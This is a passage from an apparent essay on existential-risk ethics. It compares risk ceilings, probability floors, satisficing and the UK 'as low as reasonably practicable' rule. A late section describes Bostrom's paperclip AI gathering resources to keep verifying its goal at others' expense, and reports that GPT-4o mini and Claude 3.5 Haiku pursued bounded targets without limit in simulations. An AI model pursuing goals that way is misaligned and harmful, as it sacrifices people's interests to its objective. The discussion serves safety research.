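| 1%, halving each century | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Even if the risk falls every century, it may not fall fast enough to prevent eventual extinction. If the risk in century n is 1% divided by n, the sum of the risks grows without limit and humanity eventually dies out, although it still has about an 87% chance of lasting a million centuries.

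A duty to prevent premature catastrophe allows very little risk per century over very long periods, even though it does not require humanity to survive forever. To have a 99% chance of surviving a million years, humanity would need an average risk of about one in a million per century. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* reports Toby Ord's estimate that natural hazards pose a risk of about one in 10,000 over the next century. If that level continued for a million years, natural hazards alone would leave humanity only a 37% chance of survival.

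Ord uses the term "existential security" for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. This is demanding, because a risk of 0.1% per century sounds low but becomes very dangerous over a thousand centuries. To have any chance of surviving indefinitely, humanity would have to keep reducing the risk per century fast enough for the sum over all centuries to stay finite.

### A ceiling for all time

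Suppose the four policies' risks are all for this century, and the government replaces its 1% ceiling for the century with a 1% ceiling on the risk of catastrophe at any time. Policy B would use the whole allowance this century and leave none for later generations. Policy C, with a risk of 0.5%, could comply only if the risk then halved every century, or fell in some other way that kept the later total to about 0.5%. Policy D would leave slightly more of the allowance for later generations but make the present generation 50 units worse off.

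A ceiling on total risk for all time therefore restores much of the pressure to minimise, because every further reduction leaves more room for risks that later generations may be unable to avoid. The ceiling still differs from the minimisation rule, because a government may stop reducing risk once it can expect the total for all time to stay below 1%. It may also accept slightly more risk now if this reduces later risk by more, as testing a new vaccine technology might.

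But such a plan may not exist. As Thorstad reports, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If that estimate is roughly correct and nobody can reduce the risk quickly, a 1% ceiling for all time is already impossible to meet. A government that then chooses the least risky option will end up with total surveillance again.

### Why high future risk can make reducing risk less valuable

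People who weigh costs against benefits should respond to persistent danger quite differently. Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord, in which every century that humanity survives is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future, including the present century, is

v × (1 − r) / r.

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

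Suppose people can reduce this century's risk, r, by a fraction f but cannot affect later risks. Surviving this century is worth v/r, counting the century itself and everything expected to follow. The reduction makes survival more likely by f × r, so it is worth f × r × v/r = f × v. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half as much as a century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Even eliminating it would be worth no more than one century. That could be well worth having, but it is far less than the astronomical value Bostrom attached to reducing existential risk.

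If centuries become more valuable over time, reducing risk is worth more, but high risk lowers the value of that reduction even more sharply. When the value of each century grows with the square of its number, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20%, and 49,950 times if it is 0.2%. Longer-lasting reductions may not help much either. In the original model, cutting the risk in every century by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century's value if the risk starts at 20%.

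This changes the government's choice among the four policies. Suppose each later century is worth 100 units, the same as policy A's other benefits, and carries a constant risk that the government cannot change. The value of surviving the present century (K in the discussion of Maxipok) then depends on that later risk.

| Risk in each later century | Value of later centuries (K) | Policy with the highest expected value |
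|---|---|---|
| 30% | 233 | A |
| 10% | 900 | B |
| 1% | 9,900 | C |
| 0.05% | 199,900 | D |
| 0.005% | 1,999,900 | Fifth policy |

The government should make its largest sacrifices for safety now if it expects later centuries to be safe. If it expects them to be very dangerous, it should accept more risk now and concentrate on the people alive today.

Someone who thinks that the present risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value must therefore also think that the risk will soon fall, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% daily chance of dying. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes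 sense to spend a great deal on surviving it. If it lasts all year, survival is so unlikely that the person should try to enjoy the time left.

Ord hopes that humanity will grow out of its dangerous youth by becoming more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad finds this too vague to justify expecting a large, rapid fall in risk. He argues that since some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, uniting all countries would make reducing risk at most twenty times more important to those in charge. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord attributes nearly all of the present risk to human activity.

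Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument using an economic model. In it, richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions, the best allocation of resources makes risk fall exponentially towards zero, so the sum of the risks is finite, as lasting survival requires. Thorstad objects that the main dangers come from new technology, whereas in the model they come from consumption. He adds that real governments underfund safety because each country gets only part of the benefit. Together, these objections make it hard to rely on a rapid fall in risk, though neither shows that risk will stay high. Thorstad sets aside the argument that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to control the risks.

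Thorstad's argument is meant for people who maximise expected value, and it does much less to limit a duty with lexical priority. Suppose every later century carries a 1% risk. Humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries is 36.2% under policy A and 36.8% under total surveillance (policy D). The difference is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.55 points over the present century alone, but the minimisation rule still requires D.

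If the rule covers all future time and the 1% risk never falls, every policy carries a 100% chance of eventual catastrophe. The policies then tie, and the government may choose A for its other benefits. But if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that later generations will reduce the risk fast enough to survive indefinitely, the policies no longer tie. D gives humanity the best chance of reaching that future, so the rule requires D again, even though its chance of lasting survival is only about 16 in a billion higher than A's.

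## Ignoring very small probabilities

Many people would say that a difference of 16 in a billion in humanity's chance of lasting survival should not count. A probability floor turns this reaction into a rule, and it comes in two forms. An agent with a level floor treats any probability below a set level, such as one in a million, as zero. An agent with a difference floor treats two options as equally risky if their probabilities of catastrophe differ by less than a set amount, even when both probabilities are high.

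### Floors and the four policies

A level floor of one in a million does not affect the government's choice. Total surveillance (policy D) has the lowest risk of the four policies, at 0.45%, which is 4,500 times the floor. All four risks therefore count in full, so the government must choose D.

With lexical priority, a level floor works like a very low ceiling in Roumasset's safety-first rule for farmers. But people set a ceiling because they judge the risks below it acceptable, and a floor because they consider those risks too remote to think about.

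A difference floor of 0.1 percentage points does change the choice. The risks of C and D differ by only 0.05 points, so they count as equal, and C is chosen because its other benefits are 60 and D's are 10. A and B are still too risky to be chosen over C.

This works for four policies but not for a longer list. Suppose the government's advisers devise a series of policies whose risks rise from 0.45% to 2% in 31 steps of 0.05 percentage points, with each policy better than the one before in other ways. The government ignores the extra risk at each step, so it prefers every policy to the one before. But the last policy is 1.55 percentage points riskier than the first, which is too much to ignore, so the government prefers the first to the last. "No riskier than" is therefore not transitive, and the government's preferences form a cycle, as in Stefánsson's intensive-care series.

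The government could avoid the circle by rounding. If it rounds every risk up to the next tenth of a percentage point, C and D both count as 0.5% and it chooses C. If it rounds down, D counts as 0.4% and C as 0.5%, so it must choose D and forgo fifty units of other benefits solely because of the direction of rounding.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post that defends floors, suggests keeping a running total of the differences one has ignored and counting them once the total reaches the floor. A government that started at 0.45% could then move to 0.5% but no further, while one that started at 0.5% could move to 0.55%. Two governments with the same values and list of policies would choose differently because they started in different places.

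### The case for ignoring remote possibilities

Floors are mainly a response to fanaticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fanatical theory holds that for any certain benefit, and any probability however small, some prize is so large that a gamble on it is better, and that for any certain harm, some outcome is so bad that even a tiny chance of it is worse. Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no limit. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange. He is almost certainly lying, but if you maximise expected value, you will hand over the wallet when the promised reward is large enough.

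*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) describes a case with higher stakes. Satan offers to toss a coin that will bring humanity an astronomical number of happy planets if it lands heads and fifty years of agony for everyone if it lands tails. He will repeat the offer every fifty years, up to 20 million times, but the coin is so biased towards tails that it will almost certainly never land heads. If the prize is big enough, someone who maximises expected value must accept every time, which makes a billion years of agony nearly certain. A threshold duty would forbid this, though a threshold duty with lexical priority is just as sensitive to tiny chances of catastrophe.

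The idea of a floor goes back at least to 1714, when the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero to explain why nobody would pay much for the St Petersburg game, a gamble whose average prize is infinite. Among recent defenders, Bradley Monton thinks people should ignore small enough probabilities, while Nicholas J. J. Smith thinks they may but need not. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, reports that the same idea appears throughout writing on public health, medicine and risk assessment, where it is called the *de minimis* principle. *De minimis* risks are those small enough to neglect. *Bounding the Long Tail*, a 2026 paper, proposes a floor for autonomous AI systems so that nobody can exploit them as the mugger exploits his victim.

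Philosophers who believe in absolute duties have another reason to want a probability below which risks can be ignored. As Barrington notes, Shelly Kagan objected that if people had to minimise their chance of killing anyone, they would have to huddle in a corner and try not to breathe too loudly.

Kosonen reports three suggestions for where the floor should be. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily chances of death at 47 and at 37, because he thought nobody worried about that difference. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks that the right floor varies from person to person, within reason. The table applies each as a level floor to figures from earlier examples, taking each risk on its own.

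| Probability of catastrophe | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy D: 0.45% | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Busza and colleagues' most conservative collider bound: 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| Compton's reputed limit for the atomic bomb: 3 in a million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| Dar and colleagues' collider bound: 2 in 100 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |

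None of these risks is small enough to ignore under Monton's floor. Under Buffon's, we would ignore a risk that Kent calculated as equivalent to 60,000 deaths. Buffon's reasoning also depends on the period he chose. Someone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every day for a year has ignored a total risk of about 3.6%.

### How to divide up the possibilities

Barrington argues that if we ignore probabilities below some floor, what a duty permits depends on how finely we divide up the possible outcomes. In his example, two military commanders, Boris and Doris, have absolute duties not to kill civilians. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. Doris's has a 0.2% chance of hitting a building with 99 people inside and a 0.2% chance of hitting one with 101. If the floor is 0.3%,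 Boris must not fire, but Doris may, because the probability of each of her two possible disasters is below the floor.

The government could dismiss any risk by dividing it into small enough parts. Suppose it ignores probabilities below one in a million. If its advisers divided policy A's 2% risk evenly among 25,000 different catastrophes, such as the escape of a particular virus from a particular laboratory, each would have a probability of 0.8 in a million. The government could then ignore all of them and choose A for its other benefits.

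Barrington's remedy is to consider the probability that an act breaches the duty, however the breach comes about. This resembles Lee-Stronach's reply about a nuclear disaster. Kosonen mentions a similar proposal, which treats outcomes as the same if they have the same utility. With either remedy, the 25,000 possibilities add up to 2% again.

But once the government adds all catastrophes together, a level floor no longer excludes the risks it was meant to exclude. For example, critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. The probability of that alone may be below one in a million. If the government adds it to the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, the total is far above the floor with or without the collider, so the tiny increase counts. To ignore that increase, the government needs a difference floor, which can make its preferences circular.

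### Losing information about ignored risks

In another of Barrington's examples, a doctor has an absolute duty not to kill patients and a floor of 1 in 500,000. A dose of vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of being lethal. The doctor adds a chemical that turns the dose pink and makes it a hundred times more dangerous. Both risks are below the floor, so the doctor may give either dose, even though the pink one has no advantage.

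The doctor could use ignored risks to break ties, which would favour the original dose. That seems right when two policies are equally useful. It doesn't restore the minimisation rule, because any other benefit would still take priority over the ignored risks.

Barrington also imagines a car fitted with a device that will set off all the world's nuclear weapons if the car hits anyone. The chance of hitting someone on the way to work is the same as in an ordinary car. If that chance is below the floor, the driver may take either car, and if it is above, the driver may take neither. No floor gives the verdict almost everyone would want, which is to permit the ordinary car and forbid the nuclear one.

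Lexical priority rules out the obvious response of using a lower floor when more is at stake, because deciding how much lower means weighing the loss against the benefit of the journey, as the b/L ceiling did.

Ignoring a possibility also affects decisions about preparing for it. In Barrington's example, you have promised not to play the trumpet while your housemate is at home. He is at home one night a year, so the chance that he is there tonight is 1 in 365. If you ignore probabilities below 1 in 350, you may play. A friend then offers to pay you a billion dollars if your housemate is at home, in return for a penny if he isn't. You must refuse, because you are treating a win as impossible. Similarly, a government that ignored a one-in-two-million risk of a devastating pandemic would have no reason to store a vaccine against it, even if the vaccine cost almost nothing.

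### Dominated choices and money pumps

A floor can also make an agent choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose a coin toss determines the benefits of two policies that carry no risk of catastrophe. Policy X gives 60 units on heads and nothing on tails. Policy Y does the same but adds a bonus on heads, which is equally likely to be any of a million different sizes. Each possible result of Y on heads therefore has a probability of one in two million. With a floor of one in a million, the government ignores all of these results and counts only the tails result. It values Y at nothing and X at an average of 30 units, so it chooses X, even though Y is as good on tails and better on heads.

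Breaking ties does not help, because X and Y do not tie. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) describe a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It sets aside an outcome only if the chance of getting something at least that bad, or at least that good, is no higher than the floor. Outcomes set aside are then used only to break ties. In the coin-toss case, the rule sets aside only the largest bonuses and correctly chooses Y.

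Tail discounting treats probabilities just above and just below the floor very differently. Beckstead and Thomas point out that improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability slightly below the floor would be no better than improving one life with a probability slightly above it. The rule may also fail to ignore small risks of extinction. Southan reports Kosonen's argument that extinction is not among the most extreme outcomes, because some futures would be even worse. If those futures have a 1 in 1,000 chance, extinction or something worse is at least that likely, so a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of extinction still counts.

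Kosonen argues that tail discounting and other floors are also vulnerable to money pumps, in which a series of individually reasonable choices leads to a sure loss. This can happen because a probability that is above the floor after some event may be below it beforehand. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that astronomers will find a dangerous asteroid this year. If they do, the government will spend 50 units on a defence that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Today, the chance that the defence will make a difference is 1 in 10 million, which is below a floor of one in a million, but its expected cost of 0.05 units still counts. Under such a floor, the government should therefore pay a little now to stop itself from building the defence later, even though it knows it would want the defence if astronomers found the asteroid.

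Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either gives fanatical verdicts of its own or makes preferences circular. But theories that don't ignore small probabilities have serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each later trade multiplies the prize by ten and the chance of winning by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them your chance of winning is below 1 in 10²¹. You must therefore take an absurd gamble, refuse a trade that looks excellent, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

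With a level floor of one in a million, you accept 13,808 trades and refuse the next. By then you have traded a guaranteed year of life for about a one-in-a-million chance of a longer life, so the floor has hardly made you cautious. A difference floor violates transitivity instead. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) concludes that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism are too great, while *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) holds that fanaticism is so counterintuitive that common sense requires a more moderate view. The debate is unsettled, and someone who wants a floor can reasonably reply that every available theory has some unacceptable consequence.

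### Many agents, journeys and lifetimes

Small risks add up whether agents ignore those below a floor or accept those below a ceiling. If 10,000 laboratories each run a one-in-two-million risk of catastrophe every year, a floor above that level lets each laboratory treat its own risk as zero. Together they create a risk of about 0.5% a year and 39% over a century.

People can also fail to prevent a catastrophe in this way. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose there are ten million systems, and each has an independent one-in-two-million chance of success. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But an operator who ignores chances below one in a million sees no point in firing, even if it costs almost nothing. If every operator reasons like this, none of them fires and the asteroid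 hits.

The operators could avoid this by considering what they can achieve together. Kosonen notes that each operator's duty would then depend on the choices other people face, even people the operator cannot influence. An operator may ignore the asteroid if theirs is the only system, but must fire if millions of others with identical systems could do so too. This is odd for a rule about one's own acts, but it seems less odd for a shared duty to protect humanity.

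The 2025 forum post defends a similar reply for a single person's repeated choices. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, so driving one mile carries about 1 in 500 million. A driver with a floor of 1 in 100 million could refuse to wear a seatbelt for each mile, and so travel all 500 miles without one. The post proposes that drivers consider their seatbelt policy as a whole. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, which is above any plausible floor.

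The post extends this reasoning from individuals to humanity. A ten-dollar donation might reduce existential risk by a negligible amount, but it could be part of a trillion-dollar effort that makes a real difference. One commenter objected that a driver who finds an excuse not to wear a seatbelt today will probably use it again, so today's decision affects a lifetime of risk, whereas a donor has much less influence over everyone else's donations.

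A government is closer to the driver because it sets rules for thousands of laboratories. It should therefore apply a floor to their total risk, just as it should apply a ceiling to that total. The total will almost always be above the floor, so a level floor will rarely excuse the government from anything.

### Which sacrifices a floor prevents

A floor is most useful against demands based on very remote possibilities. With one, someone can drive to the pharmacy without considering the chance that the trip might eventually lead to a dictatorship. A floor also limits how much people must give up for tiny reductions in existential risk. The forum post assumes that there will be 10²⁴ future people and that $4,000 can save a life today. On those figures, spending the money on any project that reduces existential risk by more than 1 in 10²⁴ has a higher expected value than saving the life. With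 a floor, a donor could ignore a researcher whose work might reduce the risk by 1 in 10²⁰ and save the life instead.

Larger efforts to reduce existential risk are harder to dismiss. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) concludes that floors do not weaken the case for giving priority to the distant future. One estimate, which Southan calls conservative, is that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. The forum post accepts that a floor this high would be implausible, so its defence of floors leaves the case for large-scale work on existential risk intact.

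But such estimates may be wrong, and a floor gives people a reason to argue about them. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises writers who assign a probability such as 1% to a strong and initially implausible claim without substantial new evidence. For example, it criticises the argument that even a small chance that the time of perils hypothesis is true makes the expected stakes enormous. A floor will never exclude a claim if people may simply assign it a probability of 1%.

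Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates small objective chances, like those in a fair lottery, from low confidence in a claim about how the world works. Someone who ignored probabilities below some threshold only when they reflected low confidence could dismiss a speculative theory about black holes while still counting an equally probable but well-measured asteroid risk. But it would be dangerous to dismiss a theory just because nobody had yet studied it.

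None of this helps with the choice between C and D. A difference floor of 0.1 percentage points selects C, but a 0.1-point risk of human extinction is not negligible. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to eight million expected deaths, before counting future generations. Even the 0.05 points between C and D amount to four million. If the government used a floor of one in a million instead, it would have to choose D over C. It would also have to give up D's last 10 units for the fifth policy, which lowers the risk by another 1 in 100,000.

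## Good-enough rules and limits on effort

Someone can accept that total surveillance (policy D) is safer than policy C, and that the extra risk at C counts, but still think the government has done enough if it stops at C. They might think C's level of risk is good enough, or that moving to D would demand too great a sacrifice.

### Good-enough outcomes and good-enough probabilities

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for how people choose when they have limited information and little time to calculate. They look for an option that meets some standard and stop when they find one. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) explains why the idea also appeals to engineers. A satisficing rule works even when several measures of performance conflict, whereas a maximising rule may need to know how much of one to trade for another. For example, a government could accept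 any policy with at most a 1% risk of catastrophe and at least 50 units of other benefits. It could then see that B and C both pass without deciding how many units of benefit a percentage point of risk is worth.

Like Maxipok, the minimisation rule treats any outcome above the line as good enough but requires the government to maximise the chance of such an outcome. To stop the slide towards D, the government has to settle for a good-enough probability, such as a 99% chance of staying above the line.

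A pure satisficing rule that accepts any risk up to 1% lets the government choose B, C or D. Telser's version of a risk ceiling is similar, but it requires the government to choose the permitted policy with the greatest other benefits, which is B.

### Choosing worse for no reason

Michael Slote brought satisficing into ethics in 1984. Most consequentialists say that people must bring about the best consequences they can. Slote thought an act could be right if its consequences were good enough. In one of his examples, a hotel manager offers a free cabin to a poor family whose car has broken down. He chooses the first cabin he finds that is large enough and in good repair, and he seems to do nothing wrong by not looking for the best one.

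Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of the theory and objects that each permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose the family is already walking to the best cabin, and the manager runs after them to move them to an adequate one. The theory permits the manager to do this because the result is still good enough.

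The same objection is more serious when humanity's survival is at stake. Suppose the government has adopted policy C, and an official proposes a change that would raise the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.5% to 1% without benefiting anyone. A rule that accepts any risk up to 1% would permit this pointless doubling of the risk. The government could add a rule against choosing a policy when another is safer and at least as good in other ways. That would rule out the official's proposal, but not one that doubled the risk for one extra unit of benefit.

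Some satisficers reply that people may settle for less only to spare themselves a sacrifice. In *You Can’t Get Away With Murder That Easily*, John Turri suggests that morality seems to require nothing more beyond some threshold of sacrifice. The manager who stops searching spares himself some trouble, but the one who runs after the family does not. Bradley argues that appealing to personal sacrifice does not save the theory.

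Richard Yetter Chappell has proposed a version of satisficing that limits the effort required. As Slater describes it in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, a situation can require only so much willpower from a person, but whatever effort they make must produce as much good as that effort could. This forbids the manager's chase, because he could do more good with less effort by staying where he was, but Slater does not think it saves satisficing.

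Chappell's proposal fits the government's problem better than the original theory does. It allows an agent to refuse a further sacrifice, but requires any sacrifice the agent does make to achieve as much as possible. A government that gave up 40 units of benefits for safety would have to reduce risk as much as that sacrifice allowed. It would then have to explain why it should stop at 40 units.

### When no option is the safest

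Satisficing may be unavoidable if there is no best option. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal person with a bottle of wine that improves for ever. Whenever they drink it, they would have done better to wait, but if they always wait, they never drink it. They have to settle for drinking it when it is good enough.

If more resources can almost always lower the risk further (premise 6), a government could be in a similar position. Suppose that for every positive whole number n there is a policy with a risk of (0.4 + 0.1/n)% and other benefits of 60/n. Policy 1 has a risk of 0.5% and 60 units of benefits, like C. Policy 2 has a risk of 0.45% and 30 units, and policy 100 has a risk of 0.401% and 0.6 units. As n grows, the risk keeps falling but never reaches 0.4%, so every policy has a safer alternative and the minimisation rule forbids them all.

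The government must therefore accept a policy that is not the safest, but this barely limits how much it can be required to sacrifice. Someone who favours minimising risk could require it to come within 0.001 percentage points of the unreachable 0.4%. The government would then have to choose policy 100 or a later one and keep at most 0.6 units of other benefits.

Real governments have limited money and time, so they probably have a safest option, and premise 6 fails once they reach it. The premise can fail long before the money runs out, because precautions create new dangers. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of protective fans on scaffolding. The fans catch objects that might fall on the public, but workers may fall while putting them up. HSE says a company should not install the fans if, with both dangers properly controlled,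 the danger to the workers is greater than the danger to the public.

This gives a factual reason to stop at C if total surveillance would make a permanent dictatorship at least 0.05 percentage points more likely. C would then be at least as safe as D, so the minimisation rule would no longer require D. But if D is still safer, premise 6 holds at C, and the rule requires D however unpleasant life under it would be.

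Simon's practical reason for satisficing is that searching for better options takes time and effort. The government's advisers could look for safer policies indefinitely, and at some point most people would tell them to stop. Under the minimisation rule, however, the advisers may stop only when more searching is not expected to lower the risk. The government can stop the search earlier to save time and effort only if it weighs them against safety.

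### Why a finite target may not limit an agent

Nick Bostrom described a similar problem for artificial agents in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose a powerful AI's sole goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be certain that it has counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. It therefore has a reason to check again and to gather resources for better sensors and more computing power. Another check might lower the chance of a mistake only from one in a million to one in a billion, but if the AI cares about nothing else, it has reason to make that check however much this harms everyone else.

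The AI's target is fixed, but the AI can always become more certain that it has met the target. A government with a lexically prior threshold duty is in the same position, because it can keep raising its chance of staying above a fixed threshold.

A designer might instead tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million or more paperclips. Turning all available resources into paperclip factories would meet that standard, so the rule allows the same plan a maximiser would choose. A quantilizer, a design by the researcher Jessica Taylor, makes such a choice less likely by picking at random from the best few per cent of the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, might take. If the source would choose a catastrophic action one time in a million, and the quantilizer draws from the best 1% of its actions, the chance of a catastrophic choice is at most 0.000001/0.01,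 or 1 in 10,000. This limit depends on how rarely the source would choose catastrophic actions, and the risk adds up over many choices.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim to bring an expected total within a set of acceptable values, then choose among the ways of doing so partly for safety. Such an agent has no reason to keep making success more certain once its expected total is acceptable. But policies with the same expected total can have very different worst cases. An expected total of 50 could come from a guaranteed 50 or from equal chances of 0 and 100. The designer could address this by adding a second total, which is 1 if there is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of catastrophe, so requiring it to be at most 0.01 sets a 1% ceiling on that probability.

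Another approach is to limit what the AI can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. Preventing this by improving the goal would require an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results, but a designer would still have to find that amount.

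Bostrom's argument is about an ideal reasoner. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, respected limits in simple text simulations. Each model ran each of four simulations ten times, with 100 steps per run. In one simulation, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. The model earned a point for each unit it added, but once the quantity was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of distance. Both models usually kept the quantity close to the target.

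The models did much worse with two quantities, even though these were independent and each had a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was 227 units too high. In another, it added more and more at almost every step and finished 10,978 units above the target. In a further simulation, the models divided ten units per step between two goals with diminishing returns and a penalty for neglecting either. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first goal from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154.

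Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these patterns by reading the logs and did not report how often each occurred. Both models were small and are now old. The runs also do not confirm Bostrom's argument, since the models moved away from their targets rather than making sure they had met them. This may have happened because they were copying their own earlier actions. Still, the tests show that a model can understand a limited goal, follow it for dozens of steps, and then behave as if the goal had no limit.

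### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law directly limits how much effort employers must make to reduce risks. They must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The main precedent, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

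HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees as grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people as obviously proportionate. In less obvious cases inspectors have to use their judgement, because HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross. A precaution may be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth, and the greater the risk, the larger this excess can be.

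In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, published in 2001, the test forms part of a framework with three bands of risk.

| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until doing more would be grossly disproportionate |
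| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, apart from any further measures that are reasonably practicable |

HSE calls these numbers guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter in practice because most industries are well below them. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

The framework sets a maximum acceptable risk and limits the effort required to reduce risk below it. Suppose the four policies' risks cover a century, and a catastrophe would kill everyone. Policy A then gives each person about a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in a catastrophe each year, which is unacceptable for the public. B is at the limit of 1 in 10,000, while C and D are in the tolerable band at about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 22,000. The government would have to abandon A and then ask how much more effort to reduce the risk was reasonable.

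But a limit on each person's risk doesn't depend on how many people would die together. For major industrial sites, HSE proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed eight billion people would be intolerable above about 1 in 800 billion a year. All four policies would fail by a huge margin. HSE did not design this criterion for human extinction, and it warns against applying it even to burst dams. It also thinks that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood".

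### Whether moving from C to D is grossly disproportionate

To apply the test, the government must put a value on reducing risk. Suppose a catastrophe that is certain to happen counts as a loss of 10,000 units, one of the weights used earlier to illustrate Huemer's proposal. Removing one percentage point of risk is then worth 100 units.

| Move | Benefits given up | Risk removed (percentage points) | Value of the reduction | Cost divided by value |
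|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 1 | 100 | 0.05 |
| B to C | 35 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.7 |
| C to D | 50 | 0.05 | 5 | 10 |
| D to the fifth policy | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |

If a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds three times the value of the reduction, the government must move from A to B and then to C, but may stop there. If the limit is 20 times, it must continue to D but need not go on to the fifth policy.

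The result also depends on the starting point. According to HSE's principles for inspectors, a company should compare each option with the present situation, then adopt the one with the lowest remaining risk unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. A government that moves straight from A to D would give up 90 units for a reduction of 1.55 percentage points, worth 155 units, so D passes easily. Even the fifth policy passes, at 100 units for a reduction worth 155.1. These totals include the large reduction from A to B, which requires little sacrifice, so they hide how little the last steps achieve. To stop at C, the government has to weigh each further reduction against the extra sacrifice it requires. HSE's simpler guide supports this approach, since it describes the test as weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further.

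A fixed limit on total sacrifice works differently. If the government need not give up more than 40 units from its starting point at A, it must choose C. The government must measure the total from A, because a limit on each separate step would not stop the slide. The move from C to D requires giving up 50 units, but the advisers could divide it into 100 smaller changes of half a unit each, all well within the limit.

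Either kind of limit is incompatible with giving safety lexical priority. The gross disproportion test compares the value of a reduction in risk with the value of what people sacrifice for it. If safety had lexical priority, no ordinary sacrifice could be disproportionate, so the test would never excuse anyone. In the example, a limit of three times the value of the risk reduction has the same effect as giving catastrophe a weight of 30,000 units instead of 10,000. A fixed limit doesn't require an exchange rate between safety and other values, but it still lets other values take precedence once the sacrifice reaches 40 units.

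HSE makes the comparison explicit in its cost-benefit analyses of new regulations. Its benchmark in 2001 was about £1 million for each death prevented. At that price, preventing the four million expected deaths that separate C from D is worth £4 trillion, before any allowance for gross disproportion. A limit on effort can therefore still require enormous spending.

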